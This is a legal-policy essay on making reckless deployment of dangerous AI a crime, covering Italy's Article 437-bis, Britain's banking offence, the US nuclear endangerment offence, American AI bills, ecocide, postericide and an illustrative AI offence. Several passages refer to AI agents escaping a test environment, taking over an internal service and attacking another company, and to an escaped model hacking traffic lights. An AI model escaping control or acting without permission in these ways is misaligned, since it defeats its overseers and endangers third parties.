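Italy has had an offence of this kind since 30 September 2026. In Law 132 of September 2025, published as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), parliament told the government to create offences for intentional or negligent failures to adopt AI safety measures. The cabinet approved a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 4 August. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September added the offence to the criminal code as Article 437-bis. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* describes it as the first general criminal provision on the safety of high-risk AI systems.

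The offence consists of failing to adopt the technical safety measures or human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, where the failure endangers people or the state. Anyone who designs, trains, produces or markets such a system can commit it, whether an engineer or a chief executive, and so can anyone who uses one professionally. Rinaldini's article for criminal lawyers, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), explains that the government added a separate rule for these users in August, covering those who intentionally leave out human oversight.

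Under Article 437-bis, the danger must be concrete, meaning that a prosecutor must show that the omission created a real danger in the case at hand. A drunk driver, by contrast, is guilty even on an empty road, because drink-driving is dangerous in general. Suppose a company sells an AI system that regulates pressure in a city's gas pipes, and its head of product knowingly leaves out the alarm that should call a human operator. If the pressure climbs to a dangerous level under a row of houses, he can be guilty even if a passing engineer shuts the valve in time. If the system never malfunctions, he has probably not committed this offence.

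A judge will also have to decide whether the missing measure could have prevented the problem. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, which analyses the June draft, suggests that the measure need only be suited to preventing malfunctions of the same general type. That helps prosecutors, because AI systems often fail in ways that nobody predicted in detail.

The prison terms in the published decree depend on what the defendant put in danger, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

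| Danger to | Omitting safety measures or oversight | Tampering with a system |
|---|---|---|
| Life, individual safety or public safety | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 6 years |
| The security of the state | 2 to 8 years | 3 to 10 years |

The June draft had put danger to public safety in the higher band. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, another report on the published decree, also mentions the increase only for state security. As a result, someone who endangers a whole city faces the same maximum as someone who endangers one hospital patient, unless the danger also threatens the state. This is a weakness in a law that might have to deal with catastrophic harm, although prosecutors could add homicide charges if people died.

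Deliberately interfering with how a high-risk system works is a separate crime, tampering. According to Rinaldini, the government included it to cover dangers from outside manipulation. Companies can also be fined when their managers or staff commit either form of the offence for the company's benefit, as Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains.

The state of mind required for the omission offence is less certain. The June draft covered both intent, which in Italian law includes *dolus eventualis*, and gross negligence. It reduced the sentence for gross negligence by a sixth to a third, so a term of one to five years would become roughly eight months to four years and two months. Rinaldini traces the gross negligence threshold to a 2017 law on medical negligence. Il Sole 24 Ore predicts that judges will also draw on medical cases, and that they will consider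 the defendant's role, how much testing was done and how new the technology was.

NT+ Diritto and Studio Cataldi do not mention the required state of mind when they describe the published offence, so only the draft is certain to include the gross negligence clause. The clause matters because, without it, an executive who never noticed an obvious danger would not be guilty.

The new article follows directly after Article 437, which punishes people who deliberately omit or remove safeguards against workplace accidents. Courts applied Article 437 after a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in December 2007. The company had put off improving the plant's fire protection because it planned to close the site. Harald Espenhahn, the German chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, was convicted of manslaughter and the Article 437 offence, among other charges, and his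 final sentence was nine years and eight months in prison. Italian courts are evidently willing to treat a budget decision as the omission of a safeguard. But they did so in a case where seven people had died and the purpose of the missing safeguard, a fire-suppression system, was well understood.

### Whether it covers frontier AI

Italian law takes the term "high-risk" from the European Union's AI Act, which applies it mainly to particular uses of AI, so the most capable models are not automatically high-risk. According to Rinaldini, a system can qualify either as a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale, or by having one of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as running critical infrastructure, identifying people by their faces or screening job applicants. A fairly simple program that ranks CVs may therefore be high-risk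 even if a model that can break into computer networks is not.

The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can fine companies that fail to do so. Breaching those duties is not in itself an offence under Article 437-bis. The government's explanatory report, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), places the decree within the Act's system of risk levels, so an Italian judge would have little reason to give "high-risk" a wider meaning.

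A frontier model can still become part of a high-risk system, and probably would if a water company built it into the software that controls its pumps. The AI Act generally puts the main duties on whoever put the model to that use, so the likely defendants would work for the water company or its software supplier. The model's original developer would be harder to prosecute, especially if its terms of use had ruled out such applications.

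This leaves a strange gap in the traffic-light example. A supplier that sold the city an unsafe AI traffic controller could be prosecuted under Article 437-bis, but the chief executive whose escaped model hacked into the lights probably could not, because nobody had intended that model to direct traffic. The tampering offence would not apply to her either, since she did not mean to interfere with the city's system.

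The Hugging Face incident would also fall outside the offence. OpenAI's prototype was for internal use, and the AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. There was no sign that the agents had endangered anyone's life. For those worried about a frontier model escaping its developer's control, Article 437-bis is mainly useful as a template. To cover that case, a legislature would have to replace "high-risk" with a test based on what a model can do, and include internal deployment.

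Timing is also a problem, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, fourteen months after the Italian offence took effect. Prosecutors could argue that the danger and the missing safeguard are enough, since a developer does not need a European regulation to know that a gas controller needs an alarm. Defence lawyers would reply that a developer cannot omit a required measure before the requirement applies. They could also cite the text of Law 132 in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, under which the Italian law creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. The defence seems to have the better argument for systems that only the AI Act regulates. A prosecution is more plausible for products such as medical devices, which already have to meet other safety rules.

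### Developers outside Italy

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. Under Article 6 of the Italian criminal code, a crime counts as committed in Italy if any part of the conduct, or the resulting event, takes place there. This would fairly easily cover a developer that markets a system in Italy. If all the decisions took place in California but the danger arose in Milan, prosecutors would have to argue that the danger is itself an "event". The wording of Article 437-bis supports this argument, because it requires the danger to result from the omission.

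Italy has prosecuted American technology executives before. In 2010 a Milan court gave three Google executives suspended six-month sentences for privacy violations, after users of the company's video site uploaded footage of pupils bullying a disabled boy. An appeal court acquitted all three in 2012, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals. The executives had not lived in Italy, and they had not seen the video before it went online.

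The Google case shows that an Italian court may be willing to try foreign executives, but imprisoning them in Italy would be harder. Italy's extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, punishable by more than a year in prison. If the American rule that a developer broke carries only a civil penalty, a US court would probably refuse the extradition request. Managers who live in Italy or travel there face a greater risk of imprisonment than the people in San Francisco who approved the system.

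### Criticisms put to the Italian parliament

Meta, which develops general-purpose models, objected to the draft in a memorandum to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies in July. Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026) argues that the offence is too vague to be constitutional. Judges would have to decide after the event whether a developer's safety measures had been suitable, with no technical standard to guide them and no safe harbour (a guarantee that a company that follows certain rules will not be liable). Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

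This is a serious objection, especially before December 2027. But courts regularly judge whether complicated precautions are adequate, in hospitals, chemical plants and steelworks, and they appoint experts to help. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that Italian judges already assess whether companies' internal systems for preventing crime are good enough. The objection is stronger for new kinds of AI failure than for the omission of an ordinary precaution, such as an alarm or an off switch.

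Meta also complained that "anyone" is too wide. The AI Act gives different duties to the company that builds a system and the company that uses it, according to how much control each has. The draft, however, could expose engineers and compliance staff at either company to prison. Meta asked parliament to limit the offence to people who breach a duty that specifically applies to them and who have actual control over the system. This limit would protect junior staff but not the decision-makers who control a deployment, so supporters of personal liability have little reason to oppose it.

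Some of the memorandum's other points are weaker. It warns that developers could be punished for the unlimited ways criminals might misuse a general-purpose system, but most such systems are not high-risk. It also treats three to ten years in prison as the penalty for omitting safeguards, whereas Rinaldini and Il Sole 24 Ore describe that range as the draft's penalty for tampering.

Meta had better support for its claim that Italy had gone further than its neighbours. At the time, it said, Denmark was the only other EU country to have added criminal provisions when implementing the AI Act, and those provided only for fines. Meta predicted that companies would respond by limiting what their systems could do in Italy, and complained that a company could satisfy the AI Act in the other 26 member states and still face prosecution in Italy.

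The final version deals with a few of these concerns. The separate rule for professional users narrows the offence for people who only use a system, and the lower penalty for danger to public safety partly addresses the complaint about harshness. Neither change gives developers a safe harbour or a technical standard. Rinaldini views the law more favourably than Meta does and approves of its focus on concrete danger to life and safety, but she too worries that courts might interpret gross negligence so broadly that it amounts to liability without fault.

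### Britain's offence for bankers

Britain took a different approach after the financial crisis of 2008, when taxpayers rescued several banks and almost none of the people who had run them faced personal penalties. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It recommended a new crime, which Parliament enacted as section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager commits the offence if:

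- the manager takes or agrees to a decision about how the bank does business, or fails to take available steps to prevent it
- the manager is aware of a risk that the decision may cause the bank to fail
- the manager's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position
- the decision causes the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Unlike the Italian offence, section 36 applies only to senior managers. It covers a director who says nothing in a meeting, because failing to prevent a decision counts as much as agreeing to it. The offence relies on separate rules under which regulators approve each senior manager and the bank records that person's responsibilities. AI companies have no equivalent system, and no law required OpenAI to decide in advance who would be responsible for restarting its tests after a breach.

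The banking offence combines elements of recklessness and gross negligence. As in recklessness, the manager must know of a risk, but the prosecution need not prove that he thought the bank's failure was likely. His conduct must also fall far below the standards of the job, a test similar to gross negligence. A comparable AI offence would make an executive liable for ignoring a known risk, but not for taking it after careful testing and outside advice.

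No prosecution under section 36 is publicly known since it took effect in March 2016. One reason is that it does not apply to earlier conduct, so the bankers who inspired it could not be prosecuted under it. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the best-known failure, that of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary in 2023, followed the collapse of its American parent. The commission expected convictions to be hard to obtain, since a bank usually fails for several reasons and a defendant can blame the markets or a predecessor.

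Section 36 is a poor model for catastrophic AI because, under its fourth element, prosecutors could not act until the catastrophe had happened. Legislators could keep the first three elements and replace the fourth with a serious danger to life. This would create an endangerment offence for named senior people, which neither Britain nor Italy has.

### The American nuclear offence

American law already has an endangerment offence for the nuclear industry. Congress added it to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island (42 U.S.C. § 2273(b)). It applies to individual directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their components. They commit a crime if they knowingly and wilfully break a nuclear safety rule and the violation seriously impairs a "basic component" of the plant, or could have done so if undetected. The maximum penalty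 is two years in prison and a fine of $25,000 for each day of the violation, or $50,000 a day after a previous conviction.

The words "if undetected" mean that a defendant can be guilty even if someone finds the defect before it causes harm. For example, a manager who knowingly ships a defective valve in breach of the rules may be guilty even if an inspector finds it before anyone installs it.

The definition of a basic component covers whatever a nuclear plant needs to keep its reactor coolant contained, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, and to prevent or limit a serious release of radioactive material. An AI law could similarly protect the sandbox that holds a model, the means of switching it off, and the monitoring that alerts staff to an escape. A manager who knew that a required sandbox was broken and ran the model anyway could then be guilty even if the model never escaped.

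Workers in the nuclear industry get unusually direct fair warning, because firms have to display the text of the offence at construction sites and component factories. More importantly, employees have detailed rules to follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and sets standards for the parts that keep them safe, so a jury does not have to decide for itself what makes a valve safe.

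That is also why lawmakers could not copy the offence for AI without changing it. Frontier developers in the United States have no federal licence and no comparable body of technical rules, so a manager would have no such rule to break knowingly. The offence also requires a knowing and wilful violation, so an executive who suspected that a sandbox was weak and chose not to investigate might escape conviction.

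Prosecutors relied on a different law in one of the nuclear industry's best-known criminal cases. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Juries later convicted two engineers, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of misleading the regulator about earlier inspections, and both received probation. Section 2273(b) did not clearly apply to them because they worked for the plant's operator rather than a supplier, and it was simpler to prove that they had misled the regulator than that they had endangered the public. The case also depended on the regulator having asked precise questions and kept the answers.

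### Proposals for AI executives

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes personal liability for AI executives. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. His proposal concerns AI systems that are highly capable, highly autonomous and able to do many kinds of work. Companies that build or run them would be strictly liable under civil law for the harm they cause, and an injured person could claim the full amount from any company involved. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

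Aguirre's test avoids the main gap in the Italian law because it depends on what a system can do rather than the market it is sold in. Under his proposed safe harbour, developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face only ordinary liability, as would those who could show that a more powerful system was safe and controllable. But he does not draft the criminal offence, and "egregious" is too vague for a court to use as a definition. His proposal also leaves open whether an executive could go to prison for creating a danger that never led to harm.

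Most of the American bills are narrower or purely civil, and none creates a general crime of recklessly deploying a catastrophically dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Criminal or civil |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | Executives and board members, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct with highly capable, autonomous and general systems | Civil, and criminal in the worst cases |
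| Gladstone AI's report for the US State Department (2024) | People who publish the inner workings of very powerful models, if Congress banned it | Criminal, possibly with prison |
| GUARD Act, US Senate (2025) | Anyone who supplies a chatbot knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, a risk that it will sexually solicit children or encourage suicide or violence | Criminal, with fines of up to $100,000 |
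| Tennessee Senate Bill 1493, as filed (2025) | Anyone who knowingly trains an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide, or to behave in certain other ways | Criminal, as a serious felony |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate (2025) | Developers that deploy advanced AI without taking part in federal testing | Civil, at least $1 million a day |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate (2025) | Developers and deployers of defective AI systems that cause harm | Civil damages |

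The GUARD Act is the closest of these bills to an ordinary recklessness offence, since a person could be guilty of supplying a chatbot while recklessly ignoring certain dangers. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote both this bill and the one on federal testing. They chose a criminal fine for chatbots that harm children and a much larger civil penalty for deploying untested advanced AI, although untested advanced AI could endanger far more people. The difference may reflect how easily lawmakers can describe the harm. They understand how a chatbot can encourage suicide, and there are lawsuits about it, whereas some of the dangers of advanced AI are still unknown and the federal tests are meant to discover them.

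California considered a limited form of personal criminal liability in 2024. An early version of Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of frontier models, would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anyone who signed a certificate they knew was false could have gone to prison. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August after industry objections, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. Its successor, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk but enforces the ban with civil penalties on companies.

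Another option is to let a regulator define the duty case by case. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order an online service to take particular steps to protect children. A company that disobeys some of these orders without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and so do senior officers who consented to the failure or whose neglect caused it. The officers face up to two years in prison. An equivalent AI law could make it a crime to run a model after a regulator has ordered the company to stop. Executives would know what was forbidden, and prosecutors would not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done.

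Relying on a regulator's order to stop works only if the regulator learns of the danger in time. The attack on Hugging Face began six days after OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. An order to stop could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had reported that breach at once and a regulator had quickly understood its importance. The law would also need a duty to report breaches quickly, and probably a penalty for anyone who decides not to report one.

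## The view that it should be an international crime, as campaigners want for ecocide

Enforcing a national offence depends heavily on the country where the developer works. If the United States and China pass no law against reckless deployment, an Italian prosecutor who charges an executive in San Francisco or Hangzhou may never get the defendant into court. Supporters of making reckless deployment an international crime think some dangers are too large to leave to the developer's own government, since the victims could be anywhere.

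The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try four crimes, and none of them covers someone who recklessly rushes out an unsafe AI model to beat a competitor. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity require an attack on a civilian population, war crimes require an armed conflict, and aggression requires one state to use force against another. Environmental lawyers have long had the same problem with mines and oil companies, and many of them want ecocide to become a fifth crime.

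### How the campaign developed

The American biologist Arthur Galston seems to have been the first to use the word "ecocide", at a conference in Washington in 1970, when US forces were destroying Vietnamese forests with the herbicide Agent Orange. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, used it in his opening speech to the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. A year later the American lawyer Richard Falk drafted a convention against ecocide. In 1985 Benjamin Whitaker, a UN special rapporteur, proposed adding it to the definition of genocide, and his version would have covered "criminal negligence" as well as deliberate harm. The UN sub-commission debated the idea and rejected it.

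When states wrote the Rome Statute in 1998, they included only a narrow environmental war crime. It applies to attacks in wars between states, and only if the attacker knows the environmental damage will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor has never charged anyone with an environmental crime, as Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly*, a briefing for lawyers who practise at the court.

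The British lawyer Polly Higgins campaigned to apply the idea of ecocide to business in peacetime. In 2010 she asked the UN's International Law Commission to recognise it as an international crime, and she wanted company leaders to be liable without proof of fault. The following year, supporters staged a mock trial in Britain's Supreme Court building, where a volunteer jury convicted two fictional chief executives for extracting oil from Canadian tar sands. In 2017 Higgins and Jojo Mehta founded what is now Stop Ecocide International.

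Late in 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation brought together twelve lawyers to write a definition of ecocide that governments might accept. Philippe Sands, a British barrister, and Dior Fall Sow, a former prosecutor from Senegal, chaired the panel, which also included a former ICC judge. The foundation published the panel's text in June 2021 as *Independent Expert Panel for the Legal Definition of Ecocide*.

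On 9 September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding that definition to the Rome Statute. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) records that Vanuatu introduced a more detailed breakdown of the crime in November. An amendment needs the support of at least two-thirds of the court's member countries, which make up the Assembly, before individual states can ratify it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the proposal in October 2024 and Nigeria in May 2025.

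Progress since then has been slow. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the working group spent most of 2025 on the crime of aggression. Jojo Mehta told the newspaper that the campaign had nevertheless moved "at rocket speed". She pointed to an October 2025 vote at the World Conservation Congress, where governments and environmental groups endorsed recognising ecocide as a crime. The vote had no legal effect on the Rome Statute. Of the 46 states that voted, more were in favour than abstained, and the few that objected included Norway and Saudi Arabia.

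Ecocide was still only a proposal in November 2026. Organisers moved the Assembly's current session, which runs from 30 November to 7 December, from New York to The Hague because of US sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions on delegates, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Weiss and her colleagues think the court is not currently equipped to take on ecocide, given its uncertain funding and the risk of wider sanctions, but they want states to add the crime anyway. An AI crime would face the same difficulties, probably in a worse form, since many potential defendants live in the country imposing the sanctions.

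### The laws it has influenced

Campaigners have had more success with national legislatures. Belgium's ecocide offence came into force on 1 September 2026 as part of a new penal code, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Mauritius created one in April, with a maximum of ten years in prison. On 15 September the Croatian government approved an ecocide bill and sent it to parliament. France has had an offence called ecocide since 2021, though it mostly increases the penalties for intentional pollution.

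The Belgian offence is much narrower than the panel's. The version parliament passed in February 2024 applies to someone who deliberately commits an unlawful act knowing that it causes severe, widespread and long-term damage. The damage must actually happen and meet all three descriptions. The offence also mainly covers matters that Belgium's federal government controls, such as the North Sea and nuclear waste, because the regions hold most environmental powers.

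The European Union's revised directive on environmental crime, adopted in April 2024, requires member states to punish the most destructive environmental offences more severely. According to a recital (an introductory passage explaining the law's purpose), these can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'", but the directive does not create an offence by that name. Governments had until 21 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's parliament was still considering its bill in July, when the Greens and the Left Party called for a separate ecocide offence.

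The Council of Europe, whose members include non-EU countries such as Britain and Turkey, opened a convention on environmental crime for signature on 3 December 2025. The convention also avoids the word "ecocide", but, according to The Brussels Times, it treats intentionally doing extensive and permanent damage to an ecosystem as an especially grave offence.

These European texts show how governments may narrow a broad definition when they negotiate over it. The panel wanted to cover people who knowingly take an unjustified risk, whereas Belgium and the Council of Europe require a deliberate or intentional act. An AI offence that excluded recklessness in the same way would miss most of the people it was meant for, since hardly anyone deploys a model in order to cause a catastrophe. It would miss fewer in countries such as Germany and Italy, where intention includes *dolus eventualis*.

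The International Union for Conservation of Nature and the American branch of the International Law Association want to take another route by adding "environmental destruction" to a planned UN convention on crimes against humanity. The convention would oblige states to prosecute the crime themselves, so less would depend on the ICC. In *Criminalising Catastrophe*, Rohini Mehta (2026) considers this laudable but says it has structural problems, because the convention copies the Rome Statute's requirement of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. That requirement would exclude nearly all reckless AI deployment, since a developer whose model escapes may endanger millions of people without attacking them.

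### What the 2021 definition requires

Under the panel's definition, which Vanuatu copied, a person commits ecocide if:

- the person does something, or fails to do something, that is substantially likely to damage the environment
- the likely damage is severe, and is also either widespread or long-term
- the person knows how likely the damage is
- the conduct is either unlawful or "wanton".

Damage is severe if it involves very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life. It is widespread if it crosses a border, extends beyond a limited area, or affects a whole species or ecosystem or a large number of people. It is long-term if the environment cannot recover naturally within a reasonable time.

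The words "either widespread or long-term" are a compromise between two treaties from the 1970s. The treaty on manipulating the environment as a weapon requires damage to be widespread, long-lasting or severe, while the treaty on the conduct of war requires all three. The panel thought damage should always have to be severe, but that requiring all three would let too many people off. A leak that poisoned a city's water for a year would be severe and widespread but not long-term. Radioactive waste that made one small valley uninhabitable might be severe and long-term without being widespread.

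Ecocide would be an endangerment offence, so a defendant could be convicted even if none of this damage happened. Kate Mackintosh, one of the panel's deputy chairs, explains in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that prosecutors would not have to prove that the damage would have been avoided without the defendant. She was thinking of climate change, to which thousands of companies contribute. The same rule would help prosecutors after an AI disaster that involved one company's model, another company's software and a third party's careless instructions.

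Mackintosh adds that other international crimes already work this way. McKinnon, who coined the term postericide, wrote in 2017 that international law had no precedent for a crime of endangerment. Mackintosh has the stronger argument, because a person commits the existing environmental war crime by launching the attack, whether or not the damage follows. But the attacker must know that the attack *will* cause excessive damage. Punishing someone who knew only that damage was substantially likely would still extend the law considerably.

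The panel made that extension because it thought the ICC's usual standard would exclude very blameworthy people. That standard requires a defendant to be aware that a result is almost certain, and environmental harm is rarely so predictable. The commentary that Vanuatu submitted compares the new standard to recklessness and *dolus eventualis*.

#### Unlawful or wanton

Ordinary, useful projects can also cause severe and lasting damage. A new railway might destroy a wetland, and a housing estate might cover the last habitat of a rare plant. The panel did not want to criminalize everyone who builds such things, so the definition also requires the conduct to be unlawful or wanton.

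Conduct is unlawful if it breaks national or international law. The panel included national law because international environmental law contains few outright prohibitions. But a company could move its most harmful work to a country with weak environmental laws. The word "wanton" covers conduct that is legal where it takes place. It means acting with reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated".

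Suppose a mining company wants to tip its waste into a river in a country that allows this. The mine would employ 300 people for eight years. The company's engineers tell the director that the waste will probably kill the fish for decades, and 40,000 people downstream make their living by fishing. A court would probably find the damage clearly excessive. If the company were building a sewage works that harmed the river during construction but would keep it clean afterwards, the benefits might well justify the damage. In each case, the court would judge the decision by what was foreseeable at the time, not by how things turned out.

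According to the commentary, the director can be guilty without having weighed the two sides, if he was so indifferent to his environmental duties that he "fail[ed] to even consider" the balance. So it would be no defence that he read the engineers' warning but never asked how many people fished in the river. He might avoid liability if he never sent the engineers, though, because the prosecution must still prove that he knew the damage was substantially likely. The *Honey Rose* ruling on manslaughter may protect executives who skip a safety test in the same way.

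The definition could already apply to some uses of AI, since it does not restrict how someone endangers the environment. An executive who put an unreliable model in charge of a chemical plant beside a river might commit ecocide if she knew that a major spill was substantially likely. But if the model was more likely to shut down hospitals or empty bank accounts, the harm would be hard to describe as environmental.

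### Criticisms and the drafters' replies

Much of the criticism concerns the weighing of damage against benefits. Rachel Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, cautiously supports an international crime but objects that the test would allow severe destruction if the profits and other benefits were large enough. At the least, she would change "clearly excessive" damage to "excessive". She also suggests banning some harms outright, such as the extinction of a species, whatever the expected benefit. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides some precedent, since it forbids widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage in war regardless of the military advantage.

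Christina Voigt, a member of the panel, replied that a definition centred entirely on nature might have sent a stronger signal but would have been less likely to win over governments. Darryl Robinson, another specialist in international criminal law, defended the weighing test on principle. He argued that nearly everything people do affects the environment, so without a test of this kind the crime would cover far too much.

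Both replies are reasonable for ordinary development, where a rule against all severe damage would stop people building essential things. They are weaker for the outright bans Killean suggests, which would cover only a few extreme outcomes. Almost nobody would argue that a company should be allowed to risk human extinction if the expected profits were high enough.

Killean also thinks the mental element would be hard to prove. The prosecution must show that the defendant knew about the danger and disregarded damage clearly greater than the benefits he expected. Prosecutors have had similar trouble in war crimes cases, where they must show that a commander expected an attack to cause too many civilian deaths relative to the military gain. She cites Matthew Gillett, who suggests that courts borrow the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which uncertainty about a danger is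 no excuse for ignoring it. Judges would focus on whether the defendant knowingly took a risk and failed to take precautions. Killean accepts that some lawyers would consider this too close to negligence for such a serious crime.

She also objects that the definition is vague, since people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. The panel chose a general formula, which can cover kinds of destruction that nobody has yet thought of but leaves a great deal to judges. Killean would keep a general definition and add a list of examples. She, Robinson and four other writers debated the proposal in *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026), where they also discussed whether the crime suits a court that has historically focused on harm to people.

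The ICC can try only people, not companies. Some supporters like this because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders. Killean worries that a company would blame one bad manager and carry on as before, and that the guilty person would be hard to identify when boards and committees share the decisions.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), Catriona McKinnon proposes an endangerment offence called postericide, which concerns human survival rather than the environment. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

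She considers humanity near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is under way, meaning a process that would wipe people out if it continued. Population size alone does not determine whether humanity is near extinction. A few thousand people might be fairly secure if they could reliably have children, while eight billion would be near extinction if a physics experiment were about to destroy the Earth. A person's conduct meets the definition if it is of a kind that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

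#### Human security and future people

The badness of extinction itself would be a natural basis for such a crime, though McKinnon doubts that arguments about it belong in criminal law. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, partly because of the future lives and discoveries that would be lost. McKinnon does not reject such arguments, but criminal law protects people from harm and was never meant to safeguard the progress of knowledge.

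Her own argument is based on human security, meaning people's reliable access to basic goods such as food, health and safety from violence. People living through a collapse heading towards extinction would lose these things on an enormous scale, even if humanity recovered. Security also depends on what people can expect, because someone who expects to be attacked tomorrow gains little from being safe today. An extinction mechanism therefore harms both the people alive when it starts and those born while it continues.

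A reckless decision may come long before the harm it causes. In one of McKinnon's examples, a fossil fuel company quietly pays for research into cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments adopt the technology around 2100. The company later collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply. Most of the victims had not been born when the company began funding the research.

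McKinnon draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff to explain how anyone could answer to people who do not yet exist. Duff sees a criminal trial as a way for a community to call its members to account. If the community is humanity, it includes future people, and those who endanger them have wronged fellow members. McKinnon also offers a version that does not depend on future people. People alive today owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for later generations, so anyone who puts those institutions at risk wrongs them.

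Larry May's theory of international crimes is an obstacle to this view. May thinks such crimes generally attack people as members of a particular group, such as a religion or a nation, whereas a danger to everyone targets no particular group. McKinnon considers this the weakest part of his theory. She prefers the account of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who think that widespread or systematic violations of basic rights are enough. Their account seems more plausible here, because a crime should not stop being international when its victims include everyone.

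#### Why she includes recklessness

McKinnon distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. Someone who acts in order to put others in danger attacks them, while someone who knowingly puts them in unjustified danger for some other reason, such as profit, endangers them. National laws punish endangerment, such as drunk driving, as well as attacks, and she sees no reason for international law to punish only attacks.

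McKinnon's other example shows a limit of this approach. A president who believes climate change is a hoax pulls the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. On her account, people are reckless only if they are conscious that the danger they are imposing is impermissible, so a president who sincerely believed there was no danger might not qualify. The same would go for an AI executive who had read the warnings about extinction and honestly considered them science fiction.

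She does not think prosecutors need an exact probability. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that people should stop worrying about precise odds, above some minimal likelihood, if three conditions hold:

- the possible loss is massive
- the way it would happen is well understood, and the conditions for it are building up
- the cost of preventing it is not excessive.

Climate change fits these conditions better than AI. McKinnon lists AI among the technologies that could go catastrophically wrong, but groups it with dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory. The Hugging Face incident has since shown that agents can break out of a test environment and work together without permission. It did not show how such a breakout would lead to mass death, so AI still does not clearly meet the second condition.

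#### What she leaves aside

McKinnon acknowledges that she leaves open how a court would divide responsibility within a company or government, which excuses it should accept and how it should punish the guilty. She does not argue that anyone has yet committed postericide. She argues that making it a crime would be right in principle, but accepts that there may be practical reasons not to.

One of those reasons is that powerful people might try hard to hide what they were doing, which could make the danger worse. By contrast, Stop Ecocide International's *About* predicts that decision-makers would research the dangers more thoroughly and adopt safety protocols to avoid criminal liability.

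### Omnicide

A 2021 proposal would create a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. The crime would be distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and would have its own convention. The proposal's case for urgency is that new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could allow many governments, groups or even individuals to cause human extinction on their own.

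The omnicide proposal would cover a terrorist who used an AI model to design a virus that would kill everyone, but not the company that had released the model without testing whether it could design viruses, unless somebody there shared the terrorist's aim. Postericide could cover both. Governments would probably accept the narrower crime more readily, because almost nobody defends deliberately killing everyone on Earth. A crime that covered recklessness would be more controversial, and not only among AI companies, since states with nuclear weapons might ask whether it applied to their plans to use them.

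### An illustrative definition for AI

The ecocide definition can be adapted to AI fairly easily on paper. The following text is only an illustration and not a proposal that any government has made:

> A person commits catastrophic AI deployment if they unlawfully or wantonly deploy an AI system knowing that it is substantially likely to cause severe harm to people that is either widespread or irreversible. Deployment is wanton if the person recklessly disregards harm that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected benefits.

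| Element | Ecocide | Illustrative AI crime |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Dumping waste, or failing to repair a dam | Releasing a model, running it internally, or leaving it running after a warning |
| Likely harm | Severe environmental damage, either widespread or long-term | Deaths or destruction on a mass scale, or a loss of control that nobody can reverse |
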